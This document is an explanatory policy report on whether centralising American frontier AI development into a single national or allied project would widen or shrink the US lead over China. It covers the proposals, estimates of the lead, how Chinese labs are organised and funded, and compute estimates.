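# Would centralising AI development help or hurt a country competing with China?

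## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Within each country the companies compete with one another. Since 2024 a number of American writers and advisers have proposed centralised development, in which one body, usually under the government, would direct the frontier work that a country's companies now do separately. Its strongest form is a single project, in which a country's frontier developers merge into one organisation.

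Advocates usually justify the merger by pointing to China. A common objection is that the Chinese state is better than the American one at mobilisation, meaning directing chips, power, data, money or people to a chosen purpose by order, subsidy or pressure. If Washington turned a contest between companies into one between states, it might be competing where China is strongest. This objection combines claims about computing power, how well large organisations do research, and how Beijing would respond, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

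### What goes into a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers pass huge amounts of text, code and other material through the model and adjust the weights little by little so that its predictions improve. Later stages of training reward it for completing tasks correctly. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and it needs the same kind of chips. Compute is the computing power used for both. For a training run, it is usually measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 24 times as large, though Epoch marks it as speculative.

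A convenient unit for stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same rated performance. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that the cluster behind GPT-4 had 10,000 H100-equivalents, cost $500 million and drew 10 megawatts, as much power as 10,000 homes. The often-quoted figure of $100 million for GPT-4 covers only the rent of the chips for the final training run. Aschenbrenner thought it misleading, because a developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. The distinction matters for any merger because a single project could use its pooled compute for one larger training run or for many more experiments, and there is no reason to expect the same gain from each.

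The remaining ingredients are data, researchers and ideas. Better ideas let a developer get the same performance from less compute, so a country can be short of chips and still keep up for a while. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the two countries input by input. The United States has more chips, partly because of export controls, the limits it has placed since 2022 on sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. It also produces far more of the top AI researchers, although many of them end up working in America. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the bans on chip shipments were. His remark counts against a simple version of the objection, because a state that is very good at directing money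 would be relieving a shortage that Liang says he does not have.

### Where the proposal came from

Aschenbrenner's essays, *Situational Awareness*, came out in June 2024 and drew wide attention. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) condensed them into a list of forecasts for general readers. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across cognitive work in general. He expected the change to come as the response to Covid did, late and then all at once. After a few more leaps in capability, a frightening demonstration or two, and perhaps the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the laboratories, officials would start asking whether the country needed a new Manhattan Project. Congress would then appropriate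 trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He thought this could happen without outright nationalisation, under an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the large cloud companies.

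He described his main claim as a forecast, not a recommendation, but he also argued for the project in the chapter. He wrote that private companies cannot protect their secrets against a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that a chief executive should not have sole command of what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thought that competing firms would rush past safety problems that a unified project could stop to solve, and he wanted the West to pool its scientists and chips.

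Aschenbrenner did not claim that the government would run the project well. His account of the Manhattan Project opens with government delay and confusion. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to fund his early research. Leo Szilard, who had urged the work from the start, believed that slow officials had delayed it by at least a year. In 1941, the American committee in charge spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner called the competence of the future project perhaps the most important open variable, and said that hardly anyone was working on it. That admission gives anyone who doubts that a merger would speed up AI development a place to begin.

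The idea became an official recommendation five months later, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put it first among 32. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, and its recommendations are not binding. The report recommends that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its definition of AGI combines two rather different thresholds, since the systems would be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but that vote covered the whole document, not just this recommendation.

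The first of two specific measures is to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding to match, so that it could sign long agreements with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second is to give an American AI project a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the highest rating the government can attach to an order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders ahead of those from ordinary customers.

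Neither measure would merge AI companies. The contracts would go to more than one company, and the companies could keep competing while the government paid them and removed obstacles. The Commission used a famous name for a call to mobilise, and people who cite the recommendation as an endorsement of a single project read more into it than its measures support. The recommendation also fits awkwardly with the rest of the report, whose introduction criticises China's "centralized top-down approach" and its market-distorting subsidies to chosen industries, including AI.

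*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a more explicit case for a single national effort, mainly on security grounds. It claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory and concludes that the present arrangement cannot continue, though it concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. So by 2025 "Manhattan Project for AI" could mean a forecast, a procurement programme or a secure facility, and each could affect competition with China differently.

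### The two arguments

The objection, put as a series of premises, runs like this:

1. The American lead over China is short, a matter of months.
2. A country's pace at the frontier depends on the amount of compute, data and talent it puts in and on how well it uses them. A merger changes both, and may lower the second while it raises the first.
3. If the United States merged its frontier developers, China could answer in kind, and would centralise faster or with less waste.
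4. Therefore a merger could speed China up by more than it speeds up the United States, and the lead would shrink or disappear.

The argument on the other side has the same shape:

1. Compute limits progress, and American companies split the country's compute between them. One project could use it together.
2. A lead is worth only as much as a country can keep secret, and one project with the government's help is easier to guard than several companies.
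3. Domestic rivals hurry one another along. A single project could afford to slow down at a dangerous moment.
4. Therefore a merger would lengthen the effective lead, and let the country spend some of it on safety.

A little arithmetic shows where these conflict. Suppose that both countries now advance at the same pace and the United States leads by L months. The merger sets the United States back d months through disruption, then raises its pace by a fraction a. China responds by raising its own pace by a fraction c. After t months, the lead, counted in months of progress at the old pace, is L − d + t(a − c). Take an eight-month lead, three months of disruption and an American gain of 20 per cent. If China does nothing new, the lead after two years is 9.8 months, so the merger has lengthened it. If China raises its pace by 30 per cent, the lead falls to 2.6 months. Even if China gains only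 10 per cent, half the American gain, the lead is 7.4 months, slightly less than the eight months it would have been without the merger. These inputs are invented and prove nothing about the real world, but they show that a merger can make American research faster and still leave the United States worse off in the race.

They also expose a gap in the third premise of the objection. Only the part of c that the merger *causes* counts against it. If Beijing can command chips and power so effectively, it already has strong reasons to do so, and anything it would have done anyway belongs in the baseline. The objection therefore depends on China holding back a large capacity to mobilise, which it would use only in response to Washington centralising. That may be true, but it is a much more specific claim than "China is good at mobilisation".

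Two weeks after the Commission reported, Hadshar and Davidson discussed most of these considerations in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they labelled a rough research note. They began with a point in favour of merging. If pooled compute makes American development faster, the lead grows, and the United States has less need to race and more time to pause near the end. They then listed what might cancel this gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, and it would try harder to steal the models. A government that had merged its laboratories to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead. China might also centralise, which would leave the lead unchanged, or reduce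 it if China proved "faster and more efficient at centralising".

Hadshar and Davidson raise the possibility that China centralises better only in a parenthesis, with no evidence, so their note is not quite the statement of the objection that people sometimes take it for. They conclude that the effect of centralising is very unclear. Their best guess is that it would be net bad, because it would concentrate power in a single project tied to the government and raise the risk of a coup or a lasting dictatorship. They also guess that merging would not much improve the odds of reaching AGI before China. They would change their minds if China lacked the compute to compete, or if the American merger turned out to be surprisingly efficient. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are, and they sketch a compromise in which a central body does the initial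 training and safety testing and private companies adapt and sell the results.

Adam Thierer's opposition is more general. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, he argues that competition is a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so a system that lets many firms try and fail will find the good ones sooner than officials who must pick. This supports the objection's second premise, on how well a country uses its inputs, and does not depend on any view of China. If Thierer is right, a merger would slow the United States down even if China did not react to it.

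Thierer also criticises other proposals, which show that many people want public control for reasons unrelated to speed. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. Thierer also cites reports that Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Such ownership differs from centralised development, because a government could hold half the stock of every laboratory and leave them all competing, or direct a merged project without owning any shares. Someone who wants the public to share in the profits may reasonably not mind if the policy loses the country a few months against China.

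### How long the lead is

The objection's first premise is the easiest to test, and several organisations have tried. They usually measure the lead as the time since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The average is more reliable than any single estimate. For example, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has an uncertainty range of about 140 to 153, and American developers needed most of 2025 to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

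The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate by a different method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method, which comes from the scoring of school exams, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ, and finds the values that best fit the results. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally and chose its tests before seeing any results. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

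DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. The two models score about the same on well-known public tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent and V4 Pro 97. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, GPT-5.5 scored 78 and V4 Pro 44. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and a test on which both models get nearly everything right cannot show much of a gap between them.

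The most quoted figure for 2026 gives a very different impression. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported, with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. This comparison uses Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 300-point lead means winning about 85 per cent of comparisons. If the leader now has around 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, which means winning about 56 per cent. So voters do find the models hard to tell apart. But most questions people ask a chatbot are too easy to separate two strong systems, and a vote on an answer is little evidence of whether a model can carry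 out a long programming job.

A percentage gap in scores is a poor guide to how far behind a model is in time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, which it equated with four months. On an index where GPT-5 scores 150, 8 points is about 5 per cent. Two reports from the autumn of 2026 therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

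It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking than to estimate its size. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared it with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan does direct CAISI to assess international competition. But it isn't obvious which result a government would prefer, since a long lead makes its policies look successful and a short one justifies more of them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the institute's estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months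 behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

The result also depends on when the models are compared. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release in July 2026. By September it had slipped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

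Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, cheaply copies some of the other model's abilities. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap between American and Chinese models without it. If he is right, part of China's apparent progress depends on access to American models, and a single American project could extend the lead by selling less to the public, even if its research were no better.

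The premise of a short lead looks sound for released models. The lead averages well under a year on broad measures that convert the gap into time, so a reorganisation that halted American work for eight months could use up all of it. The lead in unreleased models may differ, and it probably matters more for a race to AGI. Companies on both sides have systems that outsiders have not tested, and a merger that cut back public releases would make that lead even harder to measure.

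## How the United States and China organise frontier AI

Private companies build the leading AI models in both the United States and China. Both governments have moved closer to those companies since 2025, but neither has merged them. The objection is therefore wrong to contrast an American market with a Chinese command system. An American merger would not copy a system that China already has and knows how to run.

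### A scale of centralisation

People use "government control" for arrangements that differ widely in who decides which research to pursue, how to allocate compute, and when to release a model. The table lists six of these arrangements, roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

| Arrangement | Research | Compute | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coordination | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides, after any outside tests it has accepted |
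| Shared public compute | Each user decides | A public body allots its own machines; companies keep theirs | Each user decides, within the terms of access |
| Government equity stakes | Management decides, unless the shares carry votes or a veto | Management decides, with the same exception | Management decides, with the same exception |
| Compulsory priority orders | Each company decides | The government decides whose orders suppliers fill first | Each company decides |
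| Single national project | The project's head decides, under the government | The project's head decides, under the government | The government decides |
| Allied project | A contractor or director decides, under a board of governments | The board decides, with machines in several countries | The member governments vote |

Governments can combine these steps. India's government gives domestic developers public money and access to compute, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return (Kalash, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026). Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures like equity stakes, subsidies and export controls, and that by this definition AI is already being nationalised.

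That definition is too broad for judging who would win a race. Kalash himself wants any public shareholding to be passive, with its votes capped or suspended. Only a single project, national or allied, would both pool the developers' compute and stop their research programmes from competing.

### The United States

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each choose their own research and find their own compute, so in most respects the United States has the least centralised way of organising AI development. Since late 2025, its government has tried or discussed several of the more centralised options.

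The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a form of shared public compute. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of the department's national laboratories and use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion and materials. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission does not merge AI companies. They take part as partners and still train general-purpose frontier models themselves.

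Government shareholdings have drawn more attention. In June 2026 the news site NOTUS reported preliminary talks that centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily. The government might pay the returns to households as a dividend, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The government had recently set a precedent by taking 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for nearly $9 billion. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* traced the idea of AI stakes to a proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in 2025. By July OpenAI was discussing a 5 per cent government stake, which might go into a public investment fund, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*.

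Officials disagreed about how to use the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea of government stakes. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July. Neither Bessent's plan nor Lutnick's would direct laboratories' research, so neither is likely to change the American lead much.

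The government has had more effect on the release of models, without owning any of the companies that make them. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release, which CNA noted was voluntary. The same month, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of its newest model at the administration's request. The administration also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. Hindustan Times reported that officials lifted the suspension after Anthropic assured them it had made immediate fixes. These measures don't speed up American research, and a ban on foreign customers reduces the revenue that pays for it.

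The episode also gives a little evidence of how competently Washington might run a merged project. Aschenbrenner called that competence perhaps the most important open variable. CAISI was already doing work similar to the reviews in Trump's order. According to Semafor, officials told it to stop while they put the order into effect, and its director was soon in meetings about the restrictions on Anthropic. A few weeks of confusion do not prove that the government would run a merged project badly.

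In the autumn the administration again chose the loosest option. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* describes the White House Accord as relying on outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. The accord leaves research and compute with the companies.

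Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent among the members, with investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice taking part from outside government. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

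The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would end on 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It is meant to coordinate the federal government's own work and has no mandate to direct the laboratories. According to Hindustan Times, officials said industry would remain mainly responsible for managing risk. The Force's charter also warns against overregulation, and Clayton has rejected a pause in development, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. So the administration shares the advocates' wish to stay ahead of China but has so far left the work to competing companies. The charter allows the Force to continue past its deadline or hand its functions to a government agency, and a later administration could build on either.

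### What the Defense Production Act would allow

The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises the DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission recommended. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence, and allocate scarce materials. The act's definition of national defence includes energy production and critical infrastructure, so officials could plausibly put an AI data centre's orders for transformers, turbines or memory chips ahead of other customers' orders.

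Other parts of the act let the government lend money, commit to purchases in advance and help pay for new factories. The government can also approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Laboratories might use such an agreement to share security measures while continuing to compete on research.

A priority order moves one customer ahead of others without producing more chips. If the displaced customers are also American frontier developers, the country's total compute stays the same. An order helps more when it displaces customers outside AI, or when it clears a bottleneck, such as a missing transformer that keeps finished chips idle. The act also cannot compel a manufacturer in Taiwan.

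The Defense Production Act would not let the president merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Its priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to make researchers work on a government project or stop them from resigning. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. It is less clear whether officials could order a laboratory to train a new model to their specification. The regulations generally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply.

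The federal government's best-known use of the act in frontier AI was a much milder order by President Biden in 2023, which made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A compulsory merger would almost certainly need a new law. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the laboratories would merge "voluntarily" is consistent with this, since the government could offer contracts and threaten export controls until the companies agreed.

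### An allied project

Some proposals would pool several countries' AI development. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be.

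The United States would have 52 per cent of the project's votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights, or changing the values its developers train into it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the machines down.

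The note lists two ways an international project could affect the race with China. Pooled resources could give it a larger lead than an American project would have, but bureaucracy could make it fall behind. The note tentatively favours the international project, mostly because several governments can restrain one another. That is a reasonable argument about preventing dictatorship, but it doesn't estimate how much so many vetoes would delay the project. The clearest competitive benefit would come from the members' control of chip-making equipment, and export controls already provide some of that benefit. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although the project would depend on Taiwanese factories for its chips.

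### China's institutions and companies

China has central institutions for directing technology development. Its leaders speak of a "whole-nation system", which means concentrating national resources on a chosen technology. In 2023 the Communist Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits above the ministries and sets their priorities. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund followed in early 2025, with about 60 billion yuan. The United States has no close equivalent to the commission, and a president would need time to create one.

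Funding looks less centralised. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that Chinese companies would invest 932 billion yuan, about $139 billion, in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). That is more than 15 times the national fund's entire capital. Rhodium found that state funds and related bodies supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but in chips and servers, state-linked investors supplied 47 per cent and banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14 per cent.

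The Chinese state is most active in hardware, which the country is short of, and much less active in the laboratories that design models. This supports part of the objection, because it shows that Beijing can direct capital towards a bottleneck. But Beijing is already doing this while American laboratories remain separate, so the effort belongs in the baseline for judging the effect of centralisation.

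Local governments further complicate the chain of command, since provinces and cities run their own investment funds and compete to attract promising firms. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. That year Z.ai worked with Hangzhou's city investment group on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Such competition can give a start-up several potential backers, but it can also spread chips and money across more projects than a national planner would choose.

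Chinese AI companies compete hard with one another. By the end of 2025 ByteDance's Doubao had 172 million monthly users and led a costly fight among the technology giants for control of the consumer market. Caixin Global (2025) reported that several of the start-ups known as the "AI Tigers" had given up developing foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on. In July 2026 the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 sent another Chinese developer's shares down 40 per cent in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and it claims to have used only Chinese processors.

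A planner trying to save scarce chips would probably not have spread them this way. China could therefore also gain from merging its developers, perhaps more than the United States could, because each of them has less compute. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their models' weights, which lets rivals study and build on one another's work without a merger. Beijing would face fewer legal obstacles to a merger than Washington, but it would still have to combine companies with different owners, software and research plans.

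### DeepSeek as a test case

The Chinese state initially had little to do with DeepSeek, the country's best-known laboratory, but has since come much closer to it. For years the company refused outside capital and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It changed course in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Private money therefore funded the models that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. American advocates of a national project often cite the company as a reason for urgency, but those models are poor evidence that Chinese planning is efficient.

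After that success the relationship tightened. In 2025 journalists reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company was holding their passports. DeepSeek also helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products better at running large models. The Wire China pointed out that by June 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both discussing taking stakes in their leading AI laboratories.

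The national AI fund had planned to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, but it invested only around $150 million of a total of more than $7.4 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That bought roughly 0.3 per cent of the company, which was valued at more than $50 billion. Liang himself put in about $3 billion. Most other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported. The fund cannot outvote Liang with 0.3 per cent, but its stake may give officials a better view of what the company is doing.

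DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan (almost $16 billion) in October. State-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent of it, compared with 2 per cent of the first round, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which cites figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state-owned investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written before that round, described DeepSeek as partially state-owned.

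The description is literally correct, but the share is small. The partnership that holds the second-round investors' money owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, and those investors again have no votes, according to company records reported in 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. If state-owned investors paid for 27 per cent of that holding, they own a little under 5 per cent of the company through it. OpenAI was discussing a stake of about the same size with Washington. On formal ownership alone, China's most prominent start-up would differ very little from an American laboratory that had agreed to such a stake.

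In China, however, formal ownership is a weak guide to who controls a company. The Party can put pressure on a private company without owning any shares, and DeepSeek now needs official goodwill for its planned stock market listing as well as its research. It has been preparing to list in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, and regulators must approve any listing there. If the reports about passports are right, DeepSeek's staff already live with restrictions that few American researchers would accept.

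An order to drop a line of research, or to hand computing power to a rival, would be better evidence of state command. The public accounts of the two funding rounds mention no such order. Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek would keep pursuing AGI and publishing its models, and he kept the votes he needed to do so. Beijing could probably override him, but it has not yet shown that it could do so without making the laboratory less productive. This part of the objection matters most for a race.

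### How the laboratories pay for their work

The largest difference between the two sides may be financial. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. 张 puts the annualised revenue of the two American firms at about $105 billion, with about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The six Chinese firms total about $11 billion, with about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax.

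These figures are rough. Annualised revenue projects revenue from a recent period over a full year, which can mislead when sales are changing fast. Rhodium reached a similar ratio and warned about the limits of the measure, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). The totals for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models and exclude other income that AI helps produce, such as advertising.

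Price differences also make the revenue gap larger than the gap in use. A task costs between 4 and 50 cents on a Chinese model and about $2 to $4 on Anthropic's Claude. A company that charges a tenth as much earns a tenth as much for the same number of tasks. The revenue gap is still a fair guide to how much money from sales each side can put into its next model.

Open weights also hold down Chinese developers' revenue. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, other companies began selling access to it within hours. 张 reports that Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on one marketplace, OpenRouter, fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days, and that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

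Chinese laboratories do not simply depend on state contracts either. Z.ai earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue by installing models on the premises of customers that included government agencies, state enterprises and banks. In the first half of 2026 that share fell to 13.5 per cent. The company had cut back this business because delivery and maintenance costs made it hard to expand, and had moved towards standard cloud services.

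Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. The index counts private money going into AI companies, but leaves out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own cash and much of the Chinese state's contribution, so it exaggerates the difference in resources. It is also out of date. By 21 August 2026, equity investment in Chinese AI had reached 282 billion yuan, or about $42 billion, according to Rhodium. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot had raised 179 billion yuan in eight months through private rounds and share listings, compared with about 9 billion from private investors in all of 2025.

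Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but two years later the company raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds, largely to pay for compute. Better access to capital would now help DeepSeek, so the state's ability to direct money is more relevant than it was. Yet private investors and Liang himself supplied most of that sum, and the second round raised twice its original target. In DeepSeek's case at least, state money added to funding that was already plentiful.

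American companies fund AI with money from customers, private investors and, increasingly, lenders. Five large American cloud and internet companies took on $163 billion in net debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese firms rely more on equity and bank loans, and the pace of spending is straining even the biggest. According to 凤凰网, the combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

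Rhodium estimated American data-centre investment for 2026 at about $800 billion, nearly six times its figure for Chinese AI infrastructure. The two categories may not cover exactly the same spending, but if they are close, China would have needed about $660 billion more that year to match the United States. Much of that money would have had to go on advanced chips, which export controls make difficult to buy at any price.

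## How much computing power a single American project would add

The first argument for a merger is that pooling the country's chips would give a single project several times as much computing power as any laboratory has today. This argument is sound, and pooling would bring the growth of compute forward by about a year. But that gain would come only once, and a merger could damage the commercial system that provides most of the money for that growth.

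### A national project on the scale of Apollo

The best-known estimate comes from Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a newsletter from Epoch AI. They imagined a project started by the US government that takes control of private AI chips and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed that the money and political support would be available, and asked how large a training run physical limits would allow. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

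Their calculation starts from the budget. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and NASA peaked at 0.8 per cent during Apollo, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho took the larger figure and supposed that the country spends it every year for three years, with a fifth going on things other than hardware. An H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they expected new chips to improve on that by 30 per cent a year. They then ran all the chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their rated speed, and doubled the result because the chips work twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers:

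0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

They also made a second estimate by extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American customers. They estimated that the United States would have about 27 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2027, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure for the same date, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two results. That is about 500 times their estimate for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of, and about 10,000 times the figure for GPT-4. They thought a run of that size would put the country roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

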